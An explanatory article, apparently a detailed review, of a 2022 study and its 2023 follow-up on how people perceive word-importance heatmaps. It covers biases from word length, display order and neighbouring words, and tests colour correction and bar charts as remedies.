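# How people read word-importance heatmaps: "Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text" (Schuff, Jacovi et al., 2022)

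## What a heatmap states, and how the study measured what readers perceive

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether people correctly read heatmaps that colour each word of a text by its importance to a machine-learning model. They found that colour was by far the strongest influence on how important people judged a word to be, but that irrelevant properties, most consistently word length, also shifted those judgements.

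Hendrik Schuff and Alon Jacovi contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Heike Adel, Yoav Goldberg and Ngoc Thang Vu. Schuff and colleagues presented it in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

### Scores, colours and what a reader makes of them

A model that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative returns a label without explaining it. One popular way to explain the label is to give each word a saliency score, a number for how much the word mattered to the model's decision. Schuff and colleagues treat every such method as a function that takes the n tokens of an input (words, punctuation marks or pieces of words) and returns n numbers, with higher numbers for more important tokens. The review "Great Service, Thanks Don." has six tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, so a method might return 0.9, 0.4, 0.1,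 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. (These numbers are made up, as are any later assumptions about this review.) A heatmap then colours the background of each word on a scale from white at 0 to pure red at 1.

Methods define importance differently. Gradient-based methods measure how sharply the model's output changes with small changes in the numbers that represent a word inside the model. Shapley-value methods, such as SHAP from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), average the change in output from adding a word to different subsets of the other words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists both among the main ways to score tokens and notes that researchers have recently adapted such methods to models that generate text.

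Distinguishing four concepts makes it easier to follow what the study measured. The thank-you to Don can illustrate all four.

The *communicated importance* of a word is the score the heatmap displays, here 0.7 for the full stop and 0.2 for "Don". The *perceived importance* is how important a reader says the word was to the model after seeing the heatmap. If a reader sees the full stop in red but doubts that punctuation matters and rates it 2 out of 7, its perceived importance is 2.

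*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents the process by which the model reached its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others. A common way to test such claims is erasure, which means deleting the words with the highest scores and checking whether the decision changes. Even if a red full stop looks odd, it is faithful if the sentiment model relied on the full stop.

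*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was right. A heatmap with "Great" in deep red is plausible because most people would call the review positive because of that word. It is still plausible if the model ignored "Great". Sun describes plausibility as whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable, which is a weaker requirement than being convincing.

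Researchers have put a good deal of work into faithfulness, but readers can still misunderstand a faithful heatmap. In the full stop example, the model relied on the full stop, the method gave it 0.7, and the display showed it in red, yet the reader came away believing that it hardly mattered. Schuff and colleagues explicitly separate faithfulness from readers' interpretation, so their results apply to good attribution methods as much as to bad ones.

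A faithful explanation can also mislead when the choice of words itself carries the answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this problem for highlights, which mark words as selected or not, without a heatmap's degrees of importance. In the systems it examines, one component selects some words and a second component decides from those words alone. The literature accepts such highlights as faithful because the second component sees nothing else. But the first component could decide on an answer itself and signal it through the pattern of its selection, for example by picking words near the start for "positive" and near the end for "negative". A reader who studied the highlighted words for their meaning would then learn nothing about the decision.

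To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the decisions of several such systems from the pattern alone, with the words removed. On IMDB film reviews, it predicted one system's decisions with about 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this leaves the possibility open but does not prove that the systems used the pattern. If the systems did use it, readers would misunderstand what kind of information the marking carries. Schuff and colleagues studied the more basic question of whether readers who are told that redder means more important accurately perceive how important each word is.

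### Where misreading might come from

Before collecting any data, Schuff and colleagues named the sources of error they suspected.

Readers misjudge heatmaps partly because of their own assumptions. People who try to understand a model tend to reason by analogy with themselves (anthropomorphic bias), and their view of what should matter influences their judgement of what mattered to the model (belief bias), as when they underrate the importance of a full stop. The paper connects this to the ways people mark text for each other. A student may highlight a passage because it is easy to forget, sums up the chapter, or contradicts something else, and a later reader has to guess at the purpose. Someone reading a heatmap may make the same kind of guess about a model that had no such purpose.

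Another is visual perception. In a heatmap the colour fills the box behind the word, so "wonderful" gets a patch of red more than twice as wide as "good" at the same score. If readers respond to the amount of red as well as its intensity, long words will seem more important.

The last is learning over time. Someone who has seen a hundred heatmaps may use the rating scale differently from someone who has seen two, even if the heatmaps are similar.

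The study pairs each suspected influence with something measurable: the emotional charge of a word for belief bias, the number of characters for visual perception, and the display index (a sentence's place in the sequence a participant saw) for learning. These pairings are hypotheses. The analysis can establish that longer words get higher ratings at the same score, but concluding that the larger coloured area causes this would be a further step. There could also be other explanations, such as long words tending to carry more of a sentence's content than short ones.

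### The rating task

Schuff and colleagues showed participants one sentence at a time as a heatmap and asked them to imagine a model that judged whether a review was positive or negative. Below each sentence, they asked "How important (1-7) do you think the word ... was to the model?", with one randomly selected word filled in. The scale ran from "not important at all" to "very important", and participants could leave comments. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took.

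The study used 150 short review sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. Schuff and colleagues excluded unusually long sentences (over 11 tokens) and sentences that repeated a word, since a question about "the" is ambiguous if the sentence contains two. Participants each saw all 150 sentences in their own random order. The font was monospaced, so every character had the same width and a word's coloured area was proportional to its number of characters.

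Participants rated only one word per sentence. If they had rated several, the first ratings might have influenced the later ones, and one question per sentence left time for more sentences. Schuff and colleagues included no training phase because practice would have hidden part of any learning effect, which they wanted to observe. To catch participants who clicked through without reading, they placed three trap sentences at random points in the last two thirds of the session. They replaced the one participant who failed all three.

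The words "Do you think" make this a question about what participants believe about the model. A participant who sees that the full stop is dark red, but doesn't believe it was that important to the model, will also give a low rating. The ratings therefore can't separate misreading a colour from disbelieving it. Both are failures for a designer who wants users to come away with the displayed information, but they would need different fixes.

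### Random scores and no right answers

In the main study, Schuff and colleagues gave each token a random score instead of one from a model. They drew new scores for each participant, so fifty people saw fifty different heatmaps of "Great Service, Thanks Don." They give two reasons for using random scores. The first is that random scores cover the whole range of colour intensities evenly, while a real method might produce very few scores in some parts of the range. The second is that a real model's reasoning may make no sense to a human, so a study of how people read heatmaps should include some that make no sense.

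Random scores also make a word's colour statistically independent of its meaning. A real sentiment model may well give high scores to emotional words, which would make it hard to tell whether people rate "horrible" highly because of its colour or its meaning. The drawback is that participants saw stranger heatmaps than they would in practice, which might have led them to trust the colours less.

Schuff and colleagues tested for distortion by comparing ratings with one another, without assuming a correct rating for any word. The instructions did not say which rating a given score should get. A score of 0.5 did not have to get a 4, the middle of the scale, and a cautious reader who gave 3 to every medium red had not misread the heatmap. But if readers judged importance from the score alone, then among words with the same score, ratings should not depend on a word's length or how early it appears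 in the session. If they do, something besides the communicated importance has affected the importance readers perceive.

They ran the task three times, with changes.

| Study | Language and supposed task | Scores | Raters | Ratings collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English, sentiment of reviews | random | 50 | 7,500 |
| German | German, fact checking | random | 25 | 3,750 |
| Integrated gradients | English, sentiment of reviews | from a real model | 60 | 9,000 |

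The English raters were laypeople from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave 7,500 ratings. Schuff and colleagues removed 8 for words of 20 or more characters and 50 that took a minute or longer, which left 7,442 for the analysis.

The German study repeated the procedure with participants from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to test whether the findings carry over. When an effect appears in both studies, that is good evidence that it does. Differences between the studies are harder to interpret, because the language, the supposed task, the pool of raters and the typical sentence length all changed at once.

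The last study answers the worry about meaningless colours. Its scores came from integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method starts from a baseline input with no content (for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word) and moves in a straight line to the real input. Along the way it accumulates the gradients, that is, the sensitivity of the output to each input number:

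score of input number i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the line from x′ to x

Here F is the model's output, x the real input and x′ the baseline. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they divide the whole change in output among the parts of the input. Schuff and colleagues approximated the line with 30 steps, used a ready-made sentiment model and took 150 new sentences from the same pool of reviews. They excluded anyone who had taken part before. Each participant saw 50 sentences in each of three displays. One of these was the ordinary heatmap, which accounts for 3,000 of the 9,000 ratings.

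In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff et al., 2023), the same five researchers asked new raters the same question about Wikipedia sentences and reproduced the word-length effect.

### From ratings to a hidden scale

Schuff and colleagues used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model (ordinal GAMM) to find out which properties shift the ratings after accounting for the score. The model can be built up from ordinary linear regression, one piece at a time.

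Linear regression would predict a rating as a weighted sum:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × word length + … + noise

If b₂ were clearly different from zero, word length would affect perceived importance even at a fixed score. But b₂ is a single number, so each extra character has to add the same amount. This means b₂ cannot describe an effect that rises for short words and levels off for long ones.

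The *additive* part removes this restriction. The model replaces b₂ × word length with a smooth curve, f₂(word length), whose shape is estimated from the data, and adds up one such curve for each numerical property. A penalty on bending keeps the curves from fitting noise. A curve becomes a straight line if the data don't support a bend, and a flat line if they don't support a slope either. The model can also include surfaces for two properties at once, in case word length matters more at some scores than at others. Schuff and colleagues included one for every pair.

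Besides the score, word length and display index, the numerical properties were sentence length in words, the word's position in the sentence, how common it is in the language, its sentiment polarity (from −1 for negative to 1 for positive) and its saliency rank. The saliency rank is the word's place when the words of its sentence are ordered from highest to lowest score, divided by sentence length, so the palest word has rank 1. A word's rank can change while its colour stays the same, if other words in the sentence get paler or redder. The study treated capitalisation and grammatical role as categories and fitted no curves for them. The German analysis left out sentiment polarity.

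The model is called *mixed* because it accounts for differences between raters. Each person contributed 150 ratings, and some people often give high numbers while others rarely go above 4. Without a correction, the model would treat all 150 ratings from one person as independent evidence. So each rater gets their own starting level, and also their own slope for the score, since some people use the whole rating scale for the same range of reds and others use only the middle. Each sentence also gets its own starting level and slope. In the English data, raters differed widely in both (p < 0.0001), while there were no detectable differences between sentences.

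Finally, *ordinal* describes the seven-button rating scale. A rating of 6 is higher than a rating of 3, but it may not be twice as high, and the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 6 to 7. Baayen and Divjak (2017), in *Ordinal GAMMs*, an introduction for linguists that Schuff and colleagues draw on, add a practical problem: linear regression on a five-point scale may predict anything from 0.5 to 5.1, so the analyst has to invent a rule for turning predictions back into ratings.

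The ordinal model assumes a continuous hidden scale behind the rating buttons. The sum of the curves and rater effects gives an expected value μ on this scale, random noise shifts it up or down, and the rating depends on which of seven intervals the result falls into. The model estimates the boundaries between the intervals, called cut points, together with the curves and rater effects. Only the lowest cut point is fixed, because the scale needs an anchor. Its value of −1 is a software convention that Wood documents in *GAM ordered categorical family*.

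For the English study the cut points were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. Anything up to −1 is a rating of 1, anything between −1 and 1.31 a rating of 2, and so on up to 7 for values above 9.22. Suppose that for some word and some rater the expected value is 3.0. That lies between 1.31 and 3.29, so without noise the rating is 3. Now suppose that an irrelevant property of the word adds 0.5. The value becomes 3.5, which is past 3.29, and the rating becomes 4. (The shift of 0.5 is invented for illustration; it is not an effect from the study.)

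With noise the change is one of probabilities. The model assumes that the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve for which the chance of a value below u is F(u) = eᵘ / (1 + eᵘ). The chance of a particular rating r is then

P(rating = r) = F(upper cut point − μ) − F(lower cut point − μ)

and for the two expected values this gives:

| Expected hidden value | Rating 1 or 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 or more |
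|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 15.6% | 41.6% | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| 3.5 | 10.1% | 34.7% | 39.1% | 16.1% |

The chance of an answer of 4 or more rises from about 43% to about 55%. No one could detect this shift from a single answer, which is one reason to collect thousands.

The cut points also show how unequal the raters' steps were. In the English study, the intervals for ratings 2 to 6 are all between 1.86 and 2.31 wide, so simple linear regression, which treats the steps as equal, might not have caused serious errors. In the German study, they range from 1.33 for a rating of 4 to 2.14 for a rating of 6, so that assumption would have been harder to defend.

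Each curve in the fitted model has a p-value, from a test of whether the curve differs from a flat line, and an effective degrees of freedom, which describes the curve's shape. The effective degrees of freedom is close to 0 for a curve that the penalty has flattened, about 1 for a straight line, and higher for a curve that bends. Neither number measures the size of an effect, which is how far the curve rises or falls on the hidden scale. For the English raters, about two units on that scale correspond to one step on the seven-point rating scale.

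## Which properties of words and sentences changed the ratings

The colour of a word influenced its rating far more than anything else. In the English study, the fitted curve for the saliency score spans at least ten units on the hidden scale, where the lowest and highest cut points are 10.2 units apart. Going from white to red is therefore enough to move a typical answer from the bottom of the rating scale to the top. The curve rises throughout, except close to a score of 1.

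The curves for the other properties are much flatter. Schuff and colleagues plot each on an axis that spans about one unit, including the uncertainty around the curve. About two units make one rating step, so none of these properties on its own moved a typical English rating by much more than half a step. A difference of about 0.1 in the score also produces a one-unit change on average, so the biases are about as bad as mistaking a 0.5 for a 0.6.

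The p-values don't measure effect size, since even a tiny effect gets a tiny p-value with enough ratings. F values, the test statistics behind the p-values, aren't comparable between properties either. In the integrated-gradients study, display index has a higher F than word length (7.2 against 4.2), but its p-value is 0.26, while that of word length is below 0.0001.

The table shows which properties had an effect of their own at p < 0.05 under the ordinary heatmap. The last two columns cover the experiments that Jacovi and colleagues ran on Wikipedia sentences in 2023, with random scores and with SHAP scores. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

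| Property | English | German | Integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Display index | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Saliency rank | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | unclear |
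| Capitalisation | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sentiment polarity | yes | – | no | – | – |
| Word position | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |

A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes", especially for integrated gradients, which has the fewest ratings.

### Word length

Word length was the only irrelevant property that affected the ratings every time. In English, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. In German, they rose up to about 15 characters and then leveled off.

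Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured boxes of longer words. This is supported by the effect disappearing when they replaced the boxes with bars. But box size can't explain why ratings fall again for long English words. To explain the fall, they examined how word length interacts with other properties, and found that the drop for long words grew until about the 55th sentence of a session and then shrank. They attribute the shrinking to the general rise in ratings over a session, and leave explaining the growth to future work.

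Schuff, Jacovi et al. suggest that the English and German curves differ because German words are longer and German forms compounds differently. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with the idea that readers respond to area alone, since a box of ten characters is the same size in both languages. The falling part of the English curve may be less reliable than the rest, because short reviews contain few very long words.

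### Judging a colour by the colours around it

Two of the effects suggest that people compare the colours within a sentence instead of reading each one on a fixed scale from white to red.

The first property is saliency rank. In the English study, words with the same score got lower ratings when more of the other words were redder. Some participants described comparing colors in this way. One gave "Best" a 2 because it was a lighter pink than the other words. Another, rating "Absolutely" in "Absolutely amazing job!", counted "4 different levels of highlights", placed the word third darkest and so chose 3. Comments were voluntary and the paper includes only some of them, so they don't show how many people judged this way.

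Words in longer sentences also got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues argue that a longer sentence shows a wider range of colours, which makes people reluctant to give a very high rating to a word that isn't the reddest. Because the scores were random, a word with a score of 0.7 appears with at least one redder word in 51% of three-token sentences, but in 96% of ten-token sentences. A reader who saves the top ratings for the reddest word will give the 0.7 word a 7 much less often in the longer sentence.

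Neither effect appeared in every study. For saliency rank, the reason may be partly statistical. In a long sentence with random scores, about 30% of the words will be redder than a word scored 0.7, so a word's colour almost determines its rank and the analysis can hardly separate their effects. In a short sentence, the rank of a word with a given colour still varies a lot by chance. Scores from a real method also separate rank from colour, because their spread differs between sentences. This explanation would fit the table, where the rank effect is missing only in the two studies that combined random scores with longer sentences, but neither paper tests it.

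The evidence for a sentence-length effect is weaker. The effect appeared in the first two studies but was not significant in any of the three later experiments (p = 0.23, 0.43 and 0.98).

People also seem to have treated very pale words as uncoloured. One participant rated a punctuation mark 1 because it had "no color code around it at all", and another guessed that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname. The scores have no cutoff between slight importance and none, so a designer who wants to show small influences would have to address this misreading separately.

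### Ratings rose during the session

Participants gave higher ratings as the session went on. In the English study, ratings rose almost linearly and were still rising at the 150th sentence. In the German study, they levelled off about halfway through.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that people rate cautiously at first, to leave room for more extreme sentences, and adjust once they know what to expect. The German sentences were longer, so participants saw more coloured words per sentence and might have adjusted sooner. One English participant wrote, "Now I understand the range of red colors better", and gave a rating of 7.

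This effect is hard to interpret because the ratings are self-reports. The same shade of red may have come to look more important, or people may have become more willing to give high ratings without any change in how they understood the model. Either way, a researcher who compares ratings from early and late in a session will find differences that the heatmaps didn't cause.

The integrated-gradients study showed no clear effect of display index under the ordinary heatmap, but it was a weaker test because each participant saw only 50 ordinary heatmaps. The effect appeared again in both Wikipedia experiments, where each participant saw 150 heatmaps (p < 0.0001).

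### Sentiment, position, grammar and capitals

In the English study, ratings were lowest for words with slightly positive sentiment and rose towards both extremes (p = 0.0065). With integrated gradients, the p-value was 0.063. The English analysis tested 38 effects, including 28 pairs of properties, and Schuff and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests. If none of the effects were real, about two p-values would still fall below 0.05 on average. The strictest common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.0013. Word length, display index, sentence length and saliency rank pass this threshold, but sentiment does not.

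Three further properties mattered in the German study, and all three would pass the same correction there.

A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect on the ratings in only one experiment (p = 0.0002). Schuff and colleagues included position because eye-tracking studies of natural scenes had found that viewers tend to look at the centre of an image.

Grammatical role also changed the ratings. Compared with punctuation, time expressions such as "today" added 1.70 units on the hidden scale (standard error 0.55) and numerals added 1.39 (0.36). Verbs of clauses that modify a noun, such as "sees" in "the issues as he sees them", subtracted 1.22 (0.64). Schuff and colleagues name indirect objects as another low case, at −0.48, but their figures put expletives (placeholder words like "there" in "there is") lower, at −1.01. The highest and lowest of 33 estimates will usually overstate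 the true differences, so the individual numbers are less reliable than the overall result.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that dates, numbers and embedded clauses matter more for deciding whether a sentence is factual than for judging its sentiment. The later results fit this, since grammatical role had no effect in either sentiment study but did have one in the 2023 experiment with random scores, which also used a fact-checking task.

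The last property was capitalisation. Compared with lower case, full capitals added 1.91 units (standard error 0.96) and a capital first letter added 0.41 (0.12). The German cut points between ratings were −1, 0.86, 2.42, 3.75, 5.53 and 7.67. If a lower-case word had an expected hidden value of 3.0, it would get a 4 without noise, because 3.0 lies between 2.42 and 3.75. Full capitals would raise the value to 4.91 and the rating to 5, while a capital first letter would raise the value to 3.41 and leave the rating at 4.

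| Form of the word | Expected hidden value | Rating without noise | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower case | 3.00 | 4 | 32% |
| capital first letter | 3.41 | 4 | 42% |
| full capitals | 4.91 | 5 | 76% |

Full capitals therefore raised a word's rating by about one step, which is large for an irrelevant property. But the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 3.8 units, and its p-value is 0.048, compared with 0.0004 for the much smaller effect of a capital first letter. Some of that first-letter effect may come from people considering nouns important, since German capitalises every noun.

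### Word frequency: a correction

Word frequency had no significant effect of its own in the English study (p = 0.11) or the German one (p = 0.28). It had an effect only with integrated gradients (p < 0.0001), and neither experiment in the 2023 paper by Jacovi and colleagues reproduced that effect (p = 0.84 and 0.64). That paper opens by saying the earlier study found that "word length and frequency" bias readers, which is misleading about frequency.

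Frequency did matter in combination with word length, in both English (p < 0.0001) and German (p = 0.005). The effect of length differed between common and rare words, even though common words did not get higher or lower ratings overall. The English plot of the two together spans at least 2.5 units, more than the range for any irrelevant property alone. Some of that range may come from combinations that hardly exist, such as a twelve-letter word as common as "the". The 2023 analysis could not check the combined effect, because Jacovi and colleagues left all such combined effects out of their model to keep it stable.

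### How much raters differed

Nearly every participant had their own baseline rating and their own slope, meaning how strongly colour affected their ratings. The regression pulls each participant's baseline and slope towards the average unless the data justify a difference, and in this case it changed them very little. In the English study, the effective degrees of freedom were 48.1 out of a possible 49 for the baselines and 48.1 out of 50 for the slopes. The German figures were just as close to the maximum.

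This matters for the other results too, because Schuff and colleagues fitted one word-length curve for everybody. If some people respond strongly to length and others not at all, the average curve may fit few of them, and the p-values overstate the evidence that a new group of readers would show the same effect. Finding the effect again in four further groups is better evidence than any of the p-values. But most of those groups were also crowdworkers, and an analyst who reads heatmaps every day may behave differently.

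### What the 2023 experiments reproduced

Jacovi and colleagues recruited new crowdworkers from English-speaking countries and told them that the model classified sentences as fact or non-fact. In the first experiment, 64 people rated words that had been given random importance scores, after the researchers excluded 12 others who failed attention checks. In the second, 36 people saw SHAP scores from a real language model. The largest SHAP score was 0.405, so the researchers stretched all the scores to fill the colour range.

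The paper reports reproducing the effects of word length, display index, capitalisation and grammatical role with both random and SHAP scores. Its figures support this for word length and display index. The claim is wrong for capitalisation, which had a barely significant effect with random scores (p = 0.042) and none with SHAP scores (p = 0.71).

The SHAP result for grammatical role looks like a misprint, so there is no usable figure for it. Its row contains an F value of 8,468 and a maximum of 36 degrees of freedom, which would fit the slopes of 36 raters. The row for the raters' slopes repeats the numbers from the first experiment, which had 64 raters.

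### Neighbouring words

The 2023 experiments mainly tested whether the colour of one word affects how people judge the word next to it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO". Someone asked about "York" will probably read it as part of "New York" and may not separate the importance of the two words.

To test this, Schuff, Jacovi et al. added each neighbour's score to the analysis, expressed as the difference from the rated word's score. They treated left and right neighbours separately, and distinguished neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word from those that don't. Two words counted as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit in the sentence and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia.

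A neighbouring word's colour can shift a word's rating in two opposite ways. In *assimilation*, the rating moves towards the neighbour's colour, so a deep red "New" makes a medium red "York" seem more important. In *contrast*, it moves away from that colour, so a deep red "since" makes the same "York" seem less important.

| Neighbour | Example | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | "New" when rating "York" | assimilation (p = 0.038) | no effect (p = 0.49) |
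| Left, no phrase | "in" when rating "New" | contrast (p = 0.002) | no effect (p = 0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | "York" when rating "New" | no effect (p = 0.58) | mixed (p = 0.01) |
| Right, no phrase | "since" when rating "York" | contrast (p = 0.049) | no effect (p = 0.06) |

With random scores, assimilation appeared only for words with moderate scores, between 0.25 and 0.75. With SHAP scores, it appeared for pale words, while medium ones showed contrast.

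Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues borrow an explanation from psychology. When people take in something as a whole, they tend to judge a part as more like its surroundings, and when they attend to details, they tend to judge it as less like them. A familiar phrase may encourage people to take in its words as a whole, while an unrelated neighbouring word may encourage them to attend to details.

That fits the results for random scores well, but the SHAP results less easily. Schuff and colleagues say the SHAP experiment confirmed the difference between left and right neighbours. The two sides did differ again, but this time the right neighbour within a phrase affected the ratings and the left one did not. They suggest this is because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not.

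The statistical evidence is also weaker than for word length. Of the 13 tests in the random-score analysis, only the contrast from unrelated left neighbours would remain significant under the strict correction. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues repeated the analysis with other definitions of a phrase and found similar patterns, although under one definition the p-value for the "New York" assimilation rose to 0.08. The experiments give good evidence that neighbouring words affect the ratings, but much weaker evidence for any rule about which neighbour shifts them in which direction.

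With random scores, the neighbours' influence was small. Raising a word's own score from 0.25 to 0.75 added 5 to 6.5 units on the hidden scale, while the plotted surface for left neighbours in the same phrase spans about one unit. With SHAP scores, the same increase added 1 to 4.5 units, depending on the neighbour, and the surface for right neighbours in the same phrase spans about 2.5 units. The SHAP estimates come from fewer people and less evenly spread scores, but if they are roughly right, a neighbour's colour can sometimes matter nearly as much as the word's own.

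## Two remedies: corrected colours and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to bring the importance readers perceive closer to the scores being shown. Colour correction keeps the heatmap but adjusts the scores behind the colours, so that words readers are likely to underrate get redder and words they are likely to overrate get paler. The bar chart shows each word's score as the height of a bar instead of a colour.

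The integrated-gradients study compared corrected colours and bar charts with the ordinary heatmap. Each rater saw 50 sentences in each display, so a person's rating habits affected all three. The sentences came in one fixed order. The order of the displays varied evenly between raters so that no display always came last, when ratings tend to be higher. The ordinal GAMM estimated a separate curve for each property under each display.

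### How colour correction works

The correction relies on the regression that Schuff and colleagues had already fitted to the English ratings. For each word, it needs two of that regression's predictions on the hidden scale. The value p is the prediction for the word as it stands, with its actual length, position and so on. The value p_ref is the prediction for the same score in a fixed reference context, meaning an imaginary word in an imaginary sentence. The predicted bias is the difference:

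b = p − p_ref

If b is positive, readers will probably find the word more important than the reference word at the same score, so its displayed score should fall. If b is negative, the score should rise. "Unbiased" here means only that readers interpret the word's score as they would the reference word's.

Predictions also depend on the reader, so Schuff and colleagues average each one over all 7,500 combinations of the 50 raters and 150 sentences in the English study.

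Saliency rank makes the correction harder to compute. If "Great" gets paler, other words in the sentence may move up in rank, which changes their predicted importance too. The algorithm therefore goes through the sentence word by word, moves one score a little while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for many rounds. In round k of n, the update is

new displayed score = old displayed score − α × (1 − (k − 1)/n)² × (sign of b)

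where α is the starting step. The algorithm recalculates p from the current displayed score but always takes p_ref from the original score, so the target stays in place. If a step would take a score below 0 or above 1, the score stops at that limit.

Take "Thanks" from the review of Don's service, with an original score of 0.6. Suppose that α is 0.05, that there are 100 rounds, and that the displayed score has fallen to 0.52 by round 51. The regression now gives p = 4.1, while p_ref is 4.0. The bias is +0.1, so the score has to fall. The step is 0.05 × (1 − 50/100)² = 0.0125, and the new displayed score is 0.5075. This might lower p to about 3.98, just under the target, in which case round 52 raises the score again by 0.0120. (All these inputs are invented.)

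Only the sign of b affects the update, so a word near its target keeps moving back and forth across it. The steps shrink quadratically, to 0.000005 in the last round.

Schuff and colleagues illustrate the process with the review "many thanks 2scompany ...". At the start, the regression predicts that readers will overrate "thanks" and underrate the other tokens, especially the dots. After 100 rounds, "thanks" is paler, the other three tokens are redder, and nearly all the predicted bias is gone.

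### Why bars might help

Bars differ from coloured boxes in two ways that Schuff and colleagues considered relevant. A bar's scale has visible end points, with 0 at the bottom of its drawing area and 1 at the top. A reader can therefore see that a bar is half full without looking at other words, whereas few people could recognise the shade of red that stands for half. The drawing area is also separate from the text and the same size for every word, so "wonderful" no longer gets a larger patch of colour than "good" at the same score.

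If long words seem important because their boxes are large, bar charts should remove the word-length effect. They should also remove the saliency-rank effect if people compare words with each other because colour has no fixed reference points.

### What the ratings showed

The table gives the p-value of each irrelevant property under each display.

| Property | Ordinary heatmap | Corrected heatmap | Bars |
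|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | < 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Saliency rank | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Word frequency | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Display index | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | < 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment polarity | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Capitalisation | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Word position | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Grammatical role | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

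Bar charts removed the word-length effect. The fitted curve is almost perfectly flat, with effective degrees of freedom of 0.0009, and the same number of ratings was enough to detect the effect clearly under the ordinary heatmap. The p-value of 0.38 doesn't on its own prove that no effect exists.

Schuff and colleagues expected bar charts to weaken the effect of saliency rank, but the bars did not. People apparently compare bars with neighbouring bars much as they compare shades of red with neighbouring shades, even when they can see the end points of the scale. The lack of a fixed reference point therefore can't be the whole reason why people judge importance relatively. Word frequency also mattered under all three displays, so its effect in this study probably has little to do with colour.

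Effects of display index and word position appeared with bar charts but not with the ordinary heatmap. Both effects are weak, and neither would pass the strict threshold of 0.05/27, or about 0.0019, which accounts for the 27 tests in the table. For display index, Schuff and colleagues also compared the bar-chart and heatmap curves directly and found no significant difference.

The claim that colour correction works against learning effects is harder to defend. Schuff and colleagues base it on the flat display-index curve under the corrected heatmap. But the ordinary heatmap showed no significant display-index effect in this study either, so the correction may not have removed anything. The English study does give a reason to expect such an effect, and a working correction would produce a flat curve. A better test would use each display for a full session of 150 sentences.

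Word length still affected ratings under the corrected heatmap. Schuff and colleagues describe the new effect as different in shape but equally distorting. Sentence length, sentiment polarity and capitalisation also affected ratings, although none had a significant effect under the ordinary heatmap.

Overcorrection is a likely cause. In the English study, words in longer sentences got lower ratings, so the correction makes them redder. The new raters showed no clear tendency to do this, so the extra red would create a bias instead of cancelling one. Capitalisation may have a similar explanation. The English study found no significant effect of capitals, but the correction still uses the regression's estimate for them, even if that estimate is mostly noise.

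Under the strict threshold, word length, saliency rank and word frequency bias how people read the ordinary heatmap. For the corrected heatmap, the biasing properties are sentence length, saliency rank and word frequency. Bar charts have two biasing properties.

Compared with the ordinary heatmap, bar charts also lowered ratings overall by 0.60 units on the hidden scale (standard error 0.16), while colour correction raised them by 1.11 (standard error 0.25). The cut points in this study are about 1.6 units apart on average, so bar charts lowered ratings by roughly 0.4 of a rating step and correction raised them by roughly 0.7. Correction raised ratings mainly for words with low colour saturation, which Schuff and colleagues call neither good nor bad.

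### Three difficulties with correcting colours

Schuff and colleagues report that the correction removed 94.9% of the bias from the example sentence "Great people!", 100% from "Horrible service." and 76.3% from the one-word review "Rubbish". Where the figure is below 100%, the score has probably reached 0 or 1 and can't move further. These figures come from the same regression that guided the changes, so they show that the algorithm works as designed, but they would be just as high if the regression were wrong about readers. Only the new ratings can test whether people read the corrected colours better, and those results are much less favourable.

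The reference context is also odd. Schuff and colleagues drew 10,001 random combinations of properties, predicted the perceived importance of each at a score of 0.5, and chose the combination with the median prediction. They wanted a neutral reference because an extreme one would force large changes to almost every word. Their example is an eight-letter word alone in its sentence, which readers would find so important that nearly every other word would count as underrated and need more red.

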